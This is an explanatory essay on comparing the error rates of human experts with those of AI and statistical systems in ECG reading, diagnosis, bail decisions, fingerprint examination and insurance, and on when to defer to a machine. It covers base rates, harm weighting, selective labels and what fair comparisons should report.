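# Fallible human experts and unpredictable expert machines: comparing their errors and deciding when to defer

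## What is the choice between a fallible expert and an unpredictable machine?

Computer programs now do some of the work once reserved for trained professionals, such as reading scans and diagnosing illness, and on certain tasks they make fewer mistakes than the professionals do. Some of the mistakes they do make are ones that neither their makers nor their users expected. Anyone who can consult both a human expert and such a program must decide which judgment to act on, and whether a better average record is reason enough to give up human control. The question involves medicine, law, statistics, psychology and ethics, and it predates current AI systems.

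Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, and a nurse records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The physician on duty thinks the tracing shows a condition that merely resembles a heart attack, but a program analyses the same tracing and reports a blocked coronary artery. If the artery is blocked, heart muscle is dying, and the physician should call the catheterisation laboratory (cath lab) team to reopen it. If the artery is open, the call occupies the team and exposes the patient to a risky procedure unnecessarily. The SGEM (2026), an emergency-medicine podcast, describes both harms. The physician has no time to work out why the two readings differ.

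One such program, the Queen of Hearts, is a neural network, which learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. REBEL EM, an emergency-medicine teaching site, reviewed a 2025 study in which Shroyer and colleagues compared it with doctors on this decision, using 18 difficult tracings that they showed to 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists. According to Patel, who summarised the study for the digest Journal Feed, the program was right 88.9% of the time and the physicians about 66%. The program's score amounts to 16 of 18 tracings, which is a weak basis for any general claim. A larger study also favoured the program. *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025), a news report from the American College of Cardiology, describes an analysis of past records from 1,032 patients at three centres, in which the program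 improved detection and reduced needless calls to the cath lab. All of those patients had already triggered a call, so we can learn little from the study about patients for whom nobody made one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats lack of time as a reason to regulate advisory software. Under its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software can escape regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. The agency holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review, according to the transcript published by the consultancy Innolitics as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The law firm Cooley commented on a version of the guidance from earlier the same month in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).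 It remarked in passing that the agency's worry about hurried over-reliance was controversial, since physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice. This is an objection to strict regulation, but it also concedes that clinicians commonly have to decide under time pressure.

### Ninety against seventy

The running example here is a machine that decides 90 of 100 cases correctly and a human expert who decides 70 correctly, with each ordinary error doing 1 unit of harm. Over all 100 cases, the machine's errors would do 10 units of harm and the human's would do 30. The example adapts a remark in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, a chapter that the philosopher Jason Millar and the law professor Ian Kerr wrote for the first We Robot conference in 2012 and later published in the collection *Robot Law*. Near the end they imagine a robot that gets nine cases out of ten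 right while the human "tends to score a seven". Nobody measured these numbers, but they are simple and give the machine a clear lead, so any remaining doubts about deferring to it must rest on something other than its overall accuracy.

The error rate is the share of cases that the human or machine decides wrongly, which here is 30% for the human and 10% for the machine. It is always measured on a particular set of cases. The Queen of Hearts scored 88.9% on tracings that Shroyer and colleagues had selected for difficulty, so both its rate and the physicians' rate may differ for typical patients with chest pain.

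An error can also be either a miss or a false alarm. A miss fails to detect something that is there, such as a blocked artery that then goes untreated. A false alarm reports something that is absent, such as a call that brings the team in for an open artery. The running example counts either error as 1 unit, which is a simplification, since the two can affect a patient very differently.

How much an error rate can mislead depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the population being examined. If 50 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a blocked artery, the base rate is 5%. A hospital that never called the cath lab would decide the other 950 cases correctly. It would miss every blocked artery, yet its error rate of 5% would be lower than the machine's 10%.

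Some human and machine experts also attach a confidence level to their answers. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "80% sure" on a hundred occasions, about eighty of the answers turn out right. An expert can be accurate without being well calibrated, and vice versa. If a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases but reports near-certainty in all of them, the physician can't tell from its confidence which ten to worry about.

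### Millar and Kerr's dilemma

Millar and Kerr were thinking of Watson, the IBM system that beat the two best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM was already adapting it for medicine when they wrote. They thought people would soon have to choose whether to "accept the relative fallibility of human experts and remain in total control" or hand some control to machines for the sake of better results. On this view, refusing the machine may mean knowingly accepting worse outcomes.

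The chapter starts from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted in *Wired* in 2000. It predicted that people would drift into dependence on machines simply because machine-made decisions brought better results. Millar and Kerr reject the passage's extreme ending but find its basic logic plausible and not far off. In their account, hospitals and drivers give control to machines one task at a time, for respectable reasons. The main one is evidence-based practice, the principle in medicine and elsewhere that people should choose the action favoured by the best available evidence.

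All of this assumes that the machine is an expert. They count a robot as an expert when there is strong evidence that, on clearly specified tasks that people have usually left to human experts, it consistently gets better average results than a typical expert does. "Robot" is a loose word here, since Watson has no body, so "expert machine" is the better term for anything that meets the definition.

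A machine can outperform the average cardiologist and still do worse than the particular cardiologist at the bedside, so it matters which experts the machine is compared with. Millar and Kerr's examples use different standards. Their *Jeopardy!* expert consistently beats the best human players, whereas their expert driver needs a safety record better than the average driver's by a margin experts have agreed on beforehand.

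Millar and Kerr draw on the sociologist Harry Collins to explain why such a machine might be called an expert and not just a very good tool. Collins studied scientists trying to repeat one another's experiments and found that the written method was typically not enough. The scientists had to work alongside someone who had already done the experiment to acquire what Collins calls tacit knowledge, the things a person knows how to do without being able to state the rules. Millar and Kerr see a weak parallel in Watson, because its programmers can read every line of its code and still cannot explain from the code alone why it wins.

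One might object that a real expert can explain a decision. They reply that explanations display expertise but are not the test of it, and that expertise should be judged mainly by the rate of success. This seems right, and it also shows that the parallel with tacit knowledge contributes little to the practical question. The case for following the machine rests on its record, since a random-number generator also surprises its makers and nobody would defer to one.

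### What "unpredictable by design" means

Millar and Kerr say that the systems they discuss are unpredictable by design. They contrast Watson with the industrial robots that paint cars or weld joints. Engineers fix every movement of a welding robot in advance, so a surprise means that something has gone wrong. Watson draws on an enormous, constantly changing body of text, and it adjusts how it uses that text as people mark its answers right or wrong, so no programmer can fully anticipate its answers. If one could, there would be little point in building Watson, because its advantage over human players comes from finding connections that nobody wrote down for it.

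An expert machine can be unpredictable in its individual answers or in how it fails, and the second matters more. Nobody knows how Watson will answer a new clue, yet the share of clues it gets right may be quite steady, much as an insurer cannot tell whose house will burn down but has a fair idea of how many will. Human experts are unpredictable in this way too, and it is mostly harmless. A failure is unpredictable if its kind, place or timing could not be foreseen from the system's record. During its televised match, Watson placed Toronto in the United States, a blunder that its strong play elsewhere gave no reason to expect. Millar and Kerr's definition guarantees that the machine does well on average but leaves open what kinds of errors it makes.

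Watson offered some protection against blunders by displaying its three leading answers with its confidence in each, and by responding to a clue only when its confidence in one answer passed a set threshold. A threshold like this helps to the extent that high confidence goes with correct answers, and it does not stop a blunder made with high confidence.

A recent hospital study shows how far current systems meet the definition. Brodeur and colleagues, writing in *Science* in April 2026, gave the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one patient with a blood clot in the lungs who had improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing, but the model correctly suggested that the decline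 was due to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Wei Xing noted that the model identified the correct diagnosis at triage, the first assessment on arrival, in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians.

This is good evidence that the model does better than experts at the narrow task of naming likely diagnoses from written records, though it comes from a single hospital. It is not evidence that the model is expert at emergency medicine. Gustavo Carneiro, another specialist consulted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that the task was a blinded second opinion, not a real-time decision. The researchers used the records of patients the hospital had already treated, so no physician had to choose between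 the model's diagnosis and the team's. Xing complained that the study contains no analysis of where, or for whom, the model fails, which a physician would want to know before following it.

### Three decisions that people confuse

"Should we trust the machine?" can mean at least three things, and a good answer to one may be a bad answer to another.

A hospital may choose an expert for a whole class of cases, such as all ECGs from patients with chest pain. Its managers decide months in advance and have time to study the evidence, so they would naturally look at each expert's average record. In the running example, the machine makes 20 fewer errors per 100 cases, before accounting for the risk of unusual failures.

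A physician who disagrees with the machine about a patient must decide immediately whether to defer to it, acting on its judgment instead of their own, or override it, replacing its recommendation with a human decision. The physician cannot tell from the totals of 90 and 70 how often the machine is right when the two differ, because those totals cover all the cases, including the many on which human and machine agree. The physician may also have noticed something the machine was never given, such as the patient's colour or a remark by a relative. Millar and Kerr argue that the machine's record should still usually prevail when there is no time to compare reasons.

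A human check on a machine that makes the decisions by default is useful only if the human can catch the machine's particular errors. The human's overall score is a poor guide to this, because scores of 90 for the machine and 70 for the human don't show how far their errors overlap. If the machine's ten errors all fall among the thirty cases that the human would also get wrong, the check prevents none of them, and it does harm whenever the human overrides a correct recommendation. If the human would have decided all ten correctly and somehow knew when to step in, the check could bring the errors down to zero.

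Millar and Kerr accept that a human fail-safe may be necessary early on. Kerr later went further with other co-authors and argued for changing medical liability rules so that hospitals would not slide into machine-only diagnosis and physicians would keep a meaningful part in it. This is consistent with the chapter's case for the machine, since the best single decider may still benefit from a second opinion. But an institution can mistakenly assume that choosing the best single decider also settles how others should check or override it. A hospital that adopts the machine because of its 90% success rate, and then lets physicians override it whenever they feel sure, can no longer count on that rate, because its results now depend on how good the overrides are.

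### The risk on either side

In the running example, keeping the human in charge leads to 20 more wrong decisions in every 100, a number that can be stated in advance. If the cases are ECGs, some of those errors mean that a blocked artery isn't opened in time. The errors are easy to overlook because they are familiar and affect one patient at a time.

If the machine decides, 10 of every 100 decisions will be wrong, plus any failures its record has not yet revealed. An unforeseen failure may do far more than 1 unit of harm. It may also be a correlated failure, meaning that many errors occur together because they share a cause. A hundred hospitals running the same program can all make the same mistake on the same morning, which a hundred separate physicians are much less likely to do. The machine's record may also come from patients unlike the next one. Aldo Faisal, also responding through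 the Science Media Centre, doubted that good results on Boston cases are much evidence of how well a machine would do with a 78-year-old with a head injury in London.

Millar and Kerr acknowledge that they gave little thought to how people might keep control alongside machine decisions, or to why that might be good. How much this omission matters depends largely on how bad the machine's rarest failures are, and a score of nine out of ten doesn't measure that.

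## What makes a comparison of human and machine error rates fair?

A fair comparison of human and machine diagnoses must include both sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the human or machine detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the human or machine correctly clears. If one scores 90 and the other 70 on 100 patients who all have the condition, the scores measure only sensitivity. We need specificity too, because anyone can increase sensitivity by reporting the condition more often. A program that reported a blocked artery for every patient would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

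### How the base rate reverses a ranking

Suppose the machine's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The human detects 70% of the people who have the condition and correctly clears 99% of those who don't. If half the cases in a test set are positive, the machine gets 90% of all cases right and the human gets 84.5%, the average of 70 and 99.

If the same human and machine worked in a clinic where 1% of the patients have the condition, the machine would still be right 90% of the time, but the human would be right 98.7% of the time. This is because the human does badly with patients who have the condition but very well with those who don't, and nearly all the patients in this clinic don't have it. With these figures, the two have equal error rates when about 31% of patients have the condition, and the human has the lower error rate below that.

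Whether the clinic should use the machine or the human depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the condition, and the machine misses 10 of them while the human misses 30. Among the other 9,900, the machine raises 990 false alarms and the human raises 99. Choosing the machine therefore avoids 20 misses but adds 891 false alarms, or about 45 for each miss avoided. It is the better choice only if a miss does more harm than about 45 false alarms.

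The same reasoning works for any base rate b. The machine is better when

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > [(1 − b) ÷ b] × [specificity gap ÷ sensitivity gap]

where the specificity gap is the human's lead of 9 percentage points and the sensitivity gap is the machine's lead of 20.

| Base rate | Machine correct | Human correct | False alarms that a miss must outweigh for the machine to be better |
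|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 84.5% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 90% | 96.1% | about 4 |
| 5% | 90% | 97.6% | about 9 |
| 1% | 90% | 98.7% | about 45 |

A threshold of 45 may be easy to meet if a false alarm means a second blood test and a miss means an untreated cancer. It is harder to meet if each false alarm sends a patient for a risky procedure. False alarms can also affect how staff respond. At a base rate of 1%, the machine gives eleven false alarms for every correct one, and staff may stop hurrying.

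Real studies show the same reversal. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review, includes a study by Cao and colleagues with 76 positive and 3,629 negative cases. The program detected 70 of the positives and cleared 3,431 of the negatives. Local radiologists detected only 25 of the positives but cleared 3,604 of the negatives. The reviewers correctly list the program as superior on sensitivity, but the radiologists were right more often overall, in 97.9% of cases compared with 94.5%. The program avoided 45 misses and raised 173 more false alarms, or fewer than four per miss avoided. That seems worthwhile for any serious condition, so the program is probably the better one to use here despite its higher error rate.

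The blogger David R. MacIver, in *Judgement and Asymmetric Errors*, calls the error rate "utterly useless" for most problems. He imagines a hospital that uses a statistical formula to select which patients with a possible heart attack go straight to treatment. The hospital has room for 20 or 30 more, so a doctor picks them from the patients who would otherwise wait. Nobody loses a place, so the number of misses can't rise however badly the doctor picks, though the overall error rate may. MacIver later conceded a gap in the argument. If the formula ranks patients, the hospital could take the next 20 or 30 on the list instead. His main point still holds, because more errors can mean less harm if they are of a less harmful kind.

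### Weighing errors by harm

Counting misses and false alarms separately is a crude form of harm weighting, in which researchers score each type of error by its severity and add up the scores instead of the errors. Gulen, Gözden and colleagues (2026), in *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians*, applied a finer version to a test that intensive-care units run constantly, which measures the acidity of a patient's blood and the gases in it. An abnormal result may come from the lungs, the body's chemistry or both. Doctors call a result with both causes a mixed disorder. It is the hardest to recognise, and overlooking it can delay treatment.

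The researchers enrolled 50 consecutive adult patients at one Turkish hospital in August and September 2025. Three physicians, with 6, 12 and 20 years of intensive-care experience, interpreted the results, as did ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which received a standard written summary of each case in English. A panel of experts who did not know either answer chose the correct diagnosis from six categories. The physicians were right in 41 cases (82%) and ChatGPT in 36 (72%). A gap that size could easily arise by chance in a sample this small (p = 0.267), but the study was also too small to show that the two were equally good.

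The physicians and ChatGPT differed more clearly in their harm scores. Gulen and colleagues decided beforehand that the worst error was calling a mixed disorder normal, which they termed false reassurance. Mistaking a mixed disorder for a single one came next, and confusing similar diagnoses counted least. The mean harm score across all 50 patients was 0.064 for the physicians and 0.184 for ChatGPT (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.032 to 0.220).

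ChatGPT made about 1.6 times as many errors as the physicians but accumulated nearly 2.9 times as much harm, so its average error counted almost twice as heavily as theirs. It failed to recognise 9 of the 24 mixed disorders and called 4 of them normal. The physicians failed to recognise one and called none normal. In seven of their nine errors, they diagnosed a mixed disorder in a patient who did not have one.

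The researchers based the weights on their own view of what is dangerous, and nobody measured harm to patients. Giving more weight to overdiagnosis, which can lead to unnecessary treatment, would narrow the gap. Much of the difference also comes from four patients, and the researchers describe their secondary analyses as exploratory. It is also unclear whether the physicians worked only from the written summaries or also knew the patients, because the article describes their answers both as responses to case summaries and as the attending physician's first interpretation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make different errors. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current models.

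Harm weighting did not reverse the ranking here either, since the physicians led on both measures. In the running example, the human's 30 errors do 30 units of harm, so the machine's 10 errors would have to do more than 3 units each, on average, for the human to do less harm. With a severity ratio of just under two, as in the acid-base study, the machine would still do less harm, roughly 18 units against 30.

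### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

So far we have assumed that somebody eventually learns the right answer in every case, but often the decision itself prevents this. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve very small loans. Its records came from human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the machine would have refused, the company could tell which of them was right by checking whether the borrower repaid. It had no way to check the loans that officers had refused and the machine would have approved, because those loans were never made.

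Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The outcome is visible only for the cases that an earlier human decision let through, which hides one type of error much more than the other. As D'Amour points out, a bad loan costs the lender money and appears in its records, whereas a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant, and nobody observes that harm. The ECG study of 1,032 patients described earlier has a similar gap, because it included only patients who had already triggered a call to the cath lab.

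The best-known attempt to work around the problem concerns bail. After an arrest, a judge must decide whether to jail the defendant until trial, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of these decisions to examine whether an algorithm would have chosen better than the judges. The records show which released defendants committed crimes, but not what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

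To deal with this, the researchers used the fact that cases reach judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. If the algorithm jailed the ten it rated most dangerous among the lenient judge's 90, 80 people would remain free, as many as the strict judge releases. We can compare the crimes committed by these two groups without guessing what anyone in jail would have done, because everyone in both groups was actually released and their behaviour is on record.

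Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. In their estimates, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. If these figures are even half right, leaving the decision to judges considerably harms defendants and victims.

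But these results come from a simulation, and "up to" marks the top of a range. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that a judge may care about something other than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who worries mainly about violence or racial inequity can look inaccurate on a measure of crime in general while doing well by their own standard. The researchers tested for this and still found gains.

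A further objection, which is harder to answer, is that comparing lenient and strict judges is informative only about defendants whom at least some judges release. To predict what would happen if courts released people whom even lenient judges jail, researchers have to extrapolate from similar defendants who were released. The records may not capture what made the judge hesitate, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom. D'Amour makes the general point that people use such unrecorded information when they make decisions, and that it can bias any attempt to estimate the missing outcomes.

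Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided some of these assumptions by running a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Their machine was the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores defendants using their age and criminal history. Its scores lead to a recommendation of either cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to go free, or release without a deposit. The judge received this recommendation at randomly chosen hearings and decided without it at the others.

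The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Used alone, the formula would have done significantly worse than the judge at identifying who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime. It tended to be harsher, recommending cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers also tried a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge.

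The formula never decided a case in the trial, so some of the outcomes needed for the comparison are unknown. The judge handled 943 cases without seeing the formula's recommendation. In 195 of them the judge released a defendant for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the record shows what that defendant did next. In another 89 the judge imposed cash bail although the formula recommended release. Nobody knows how those 89 defendants would have behaved if released without a deposit. If all of them would have offended, the judge was right and the formula wrong in all 89 cases. If none would have, the formula was right and the judge wrong. The possible difference between judge and formula therefore spans 178 cases, or about 19 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by combining the hearings with and without the recommendation, but they can't reduce it to a single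 number.

The bail study and the Dane County trial point in opposite directions, but they don't contradict each other. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm for the purpose, whereas the Wisconsin formula is a simple score. The courts and judges also differed, and the Wisconsin results come from interim data. The trial's result is more secure because it relies on fewer assumptions, but it covers only one formula in one county. Together, the studies suggest that "algorithms predict better than judges" is too broad a claim to test. A court would have to compare the particular algorithm it is considering with its own judges.

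### Which human?

Researchers can compare a machine with the average expert, the best expert or whoever would otherwise make the decision, and their choices vary widely. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies. Eight compared the program only with the reference diagnosis. Five compared it with specialist physicians, three with non-specialist physicians or nurses, two with standard care and two with expert panels. A program that outperforms triage nurses may be very useful in triage, but that result doesn't give a cardiologist a reason to defer to it.

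People deciding whether to use a machine should usually compare it with the person available to do the work. For a hospital with a cardiologist on duty all night, that person is the cardiologist, while for a rural clinic it is the general practitioner who would otherwise read the electrocardiogram. The machine may therefore be worth using in the clinic but not in the hospital. A comparison with the world's best experts helps show whether machines have surpassed human ability, but it matters less for this decision because few patients see those experts.

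The result of a comparison can depend heavily on which people and which cases it includes. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* tested a commercial program on the British radiologists' qualifying examination and compared it with radiologists who had recently passed. The researchers acknowledge that these radiologists may perform better than radiologists in general. The program ranked only 26th for overall accuracy, but it came close to the radiologists when the researchers counted only the cases it could interpret. They suggest that it might help where no radiologist is available to report promptly.

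Counting only the cases a program could interpret gives it a large advantage, because a patient whose scan it can't read still needs a diagnosis from somebody. A fair comparison either counts those cases against the program or measures the combined performance of the program and the humans who handle the cases it can't.

### The wrong answer key and the wrong cases

Every error rate depends on an answer key. For a blocked artery, the key can be an image of the artery, but for many conditions it is the opinion of experts. If the same experts are also being tested, the comparison is circular. Suppose a group of specialists share a misconception that affects 10 of 100 cases, and their majority opinion serves as the key. A specialist who always agrees with the majority scores 100, while a machine that is always correct scores 90 because the key is wrong in those ten cases. The key can also favour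 the machine if its developers trained it on labels from the same experts and it learned their mistake.

*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* compared commercial software with veterinary radiologists at reading images of cats and dogs. In a published commentary, critics objected that the study had no independent ground truth and a small sample. The researchers had been optimistic about wider use of such software, and one veterinary AI service already had more than 2,300 clinics as customers by March 2024.

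Gulen and colleagues avoided the worst version of the problem by using a panel that had no part in the patients' bedside care. But the panel worked from case summaries too, without knowing how the patients fared afterwards, and the researchers admit that its judgments may be subjective. A later outcome, where one exists, is a better answer key than an opinion, although it is subject to the problem of selective labels.

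The test cases may also be unlike ordinary work. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) discusses Microsoft's announcement that its diagnostic system was right on 85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 experienced physicians managed 20%. The research had not been peer reviewed. Experienced doctors don't misdiagnose four out of five of their ordinary patients, so these cases were evidently far harder than usual. They were also written accounts, so somebody had already decided which facts to include. The system may be impressively good at difficult written cases, but we can't assume that the 65-point gap would hold for ordinary patients.

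Results from simplified tests don't always hold for real patients. According to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2026), an earlier study with real patients found that doctors produced more practical and cost-effective care plans than AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. The newer study, in which AMIE did well, went back to using actors who followed scripts and communicated only by text. This format deprives doctors of much of the information they normally rely on, such as how a patient looks and moves, but it is the usual one for a text-based system. The comment also notes that general-purpose models with no special medical training scored about as well as AMIE on one of the study's benchmarks, so a fair comparison may need to include a second AI system.

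### Human errors that leave no record

Most of these problems can make a machine look better than it is, but gaps in the record of human mistakes often make the humans look better. A physician who sends home a patient with a blocked artery may never learn of the mistake, because the patient recovers, goes to another hospital or dies elsewhere. A machine's errors are easier to count. As D'Amour notes, researchers can run a machine on old cases and see what it would have recommended, but they can't ask how a physician would have decided the same case under other circumstances. A hospital that compares a program's test results with its own incident reports is therefore likely to undercount its staff's errors. A fair comparison would require giving the program and the staff the same cases and checking every answer, including those that nobody complained about.

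Researchers do not report machine errors thoroughly either. In *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the cardiologist Fraser (2026) cites a finding that only 7% of 41 randomised trials of machine learning gave details of the errors. Fraser is sceptical of much of the language around AI, but he warns against double standards and argues that a program can be useful without being infallible.

### What a comparison should report

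*Concerns over 'exaggerated' study claims of AI outperforming doctors* (Medical Xpress, 2020) describes a review in *The BMJ* of studies that compared deep learning with clinicians in medical imaging. The reviewers warned that overpromising language could mislead the media and the public and lead to inappropriate care.

Four years later, Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, found that such claims still often lacked specificity, context and empirical support. Their guidance for authors, journal editors and peer reviewers is meant to supplement existing reporting rules. VPH Institute's *The trouble with "AI beats doctors" stories* summarises the advice as checking that a claim meets those three standards and that the study's conditions are clear. This would rule out describing Microsoft's result as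 "AI is four times better than doctors", but would allow a sentence that named the 304 journal cases and the 21 physicians.

More recent advice is to make additional comparisons. *Publishing in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 editorial, says that journal editors increasingly expect results for clinicians alone, the AI alone and clinicians using the AI, and that they are often unimpressed by accuracy figures without clear clinical relevance. Fraser recommends the same three-way comparison and adds that researchers should, where relevant, measure the effect on patients' outcomes. Measuring outcomes is the hardest of these recommendations to follow, but it would reveal when a program names the right diagnosis without changing anyone's treatment.

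From this guidance and the problems above, a reader can draw up a short list of what a fair comparison must report:

- which humans took part, how many there were, and who would decide in practice if the machine did not;
- how the researchers chose the cases, and the base rate both in the test and in the place of intended use;
- misses and false alarms as separate counts for each side, including any cases that either side could not or would not decide;
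- the weights given to different errors, who chose them, and whether another reasonable choice would change the ranking;
- who or what supplied the correct answers, and whether that source was independent of the experts and the machine;
- how many outcomes remain unknown because of earlier human decisions, and how far they could move the result;
- what each side knew about the case, and how that differs from ordinary practice.

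## How often do human experts err, and how often do machines do better?

Measured error rates for human experts range from a fraction of 1% to about half of cases, depending on the profession, the difficulty of the cases and how researchers count errors. Many of these figures are rough, so claims that machines do better are often rough too.

### Diagnosis

*Diagnostic errors in the emergency department* (2022), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, estimated that emergency departments make 7.4 million diagnostic errors a year in 130 million visits, a rate of 5.7%, and that 371,000 patients a year suffer serious harm as a result.

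The researchers estimated these errors by applying rates from earlier studies to the national number of visits. The studies went back to 2000, and many came from outside the US, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The cost of diagnostic errors in the ER*. The review gives a "plausible range" of 5.1 to 10.2 million for the errors and 142,000 to 909,000 for serious harm, where the highest figure is more than six times the lowest.

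Its estimate of deaths is even less reliable. A critique in ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, traces the estimate to a 0.2% death rate from a Canadian study in which a single patient died of a torn aorta. The critic calculated that an ordinary 95% confidence interval around that one death would run from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The AHRQ researchers replied that two independent studies support a rate of 0.2% to 0.3% and that autopsy findings agree with it. Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* quotes this reply and another critic, Panthagani, who said she had already addressed those studies.

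*Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* lists seven sources of evidence on diagnostic errors, including malpractice claims, autopsies, incident reports and patient surveys. Each misses some errors. For example, claims reveal only those that someone sued over, and autopsies cover only patients who died. Reviews of complete records tend to find more. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewers found an error in 52 of 347 hospital patients, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%), and judged that 43 of those 52 were harmed. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* notes that the usual estimate for US adults treated outside hospital is 5%, or about 12 million people a year.

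National totals for diagnostic error vary too much to all be counts of the same thing. *Framing diagnostic error* quotes a range of 40,000 to 4 million cases a year for the whole US, but 7 million for emergency departments alone. The totals vary partly because reviewers disagree about whether to count a diagnosis as an error if it was reasonable when made but clearly wrong a few days later.

An average error rate for a whole profession also hides large differences between tasks. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* quotes error rates of 2% to 5% for specialists who read images, such as radiologists and pathologists, and up to 15% for doctors in other fields. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites figures showing that physicians miss 2.2% of heart attacks but 62.1% of spinal abscesses.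 The physicians in the ECG study described earlier were wrong about a third of the time, which is compatible with the 2.2% because Shroyer and colleagues had picked difficult tracings. The human expert in the running example makes 30 errors in 100 cases, which would be alarming across an emergency physician's usual cases but quite ordinary on a set of hard ones.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners are easier to test because researchers can take prints from known fingers and so reliably know the correct answers. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Each pair included a print like those recovered from crime scenes, and the examiner had to decide whether both prints came from the same finger.

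The examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 usable comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of about 0.1%. Such errors can lead to an innocent person's conviction. The examiners wrongly excluded a true match far more often, in 7.5% of comparisons, and 85% of them did so at least once. This pattern fits a profession that regards a false identification as the worse mistake.

The 0.1% figure is better supported than any figure for diagnosis, but it has weaknesses. The examiners were volunteers who knew they were being tested. They could also answer "inconclusive", and the error rate depends on whether those answers count. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by a council of scientists advising the US president, excluded those answers, allowed for chance, and concluded that the true rate of false identifications could be as high as 1 in 306. For a second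 study, by the Miami-Dade police, which was meant to test the same skill, the report's upper limit was 1 in 18, or 17 times higher. Most of the errors in the Miami study may have been clerical, such as writing down the wrong finger, but nobody could establish afterwards which ones were.

### Disagreement between experts

Insurance underwriters set the price of a policy, but nobody can say what the right price would have been. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes the noise audit, a way to assess such judgments without knowing the right answer. Several professionals judge the same cases independently, and researchers measure how far apart their judgments are, an unwanted variation that the book calls "noise".

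At one insurance company, executives wrote realistic cases for the firm's underwriters and for its claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. The executives expected any two employees to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. At a 55% difference, one underwriter would quote $9,500 for a policy and another $16,700. In an older study, 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical defendants and agreed unanimously on a prison term for only three.

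A noise audit measures disagreement, which is only part of error. For numerical judgments, the relation is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error that the whole group shares and noise is the spread of individual judgments around the group's average. If every underwriter charges 20% too little, the audit won't reveal it. A similar limit applies to yes-or-no decisions. If two physicians disagree about 20 of 100 scans, one of them must be wrong each time, so they make at least 20 errors in 200 readings, an average error rate of at least 10%. It may be much higher, because they can also be wrong together.

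The insurance figures come from written cases at a single unnamed company, and outsiders can't check them. They are still hard to dismiss, since the executives wrote the cases themselves and their estimates were off by a factor of four or five. A fixed formula has no noise in this sense because it always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

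### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of combining facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts mentally, while in statistical prediction, also called actuarial or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines them. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two methods in predicting, for example, who would succeed in training or break the terms of parole. The rule did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

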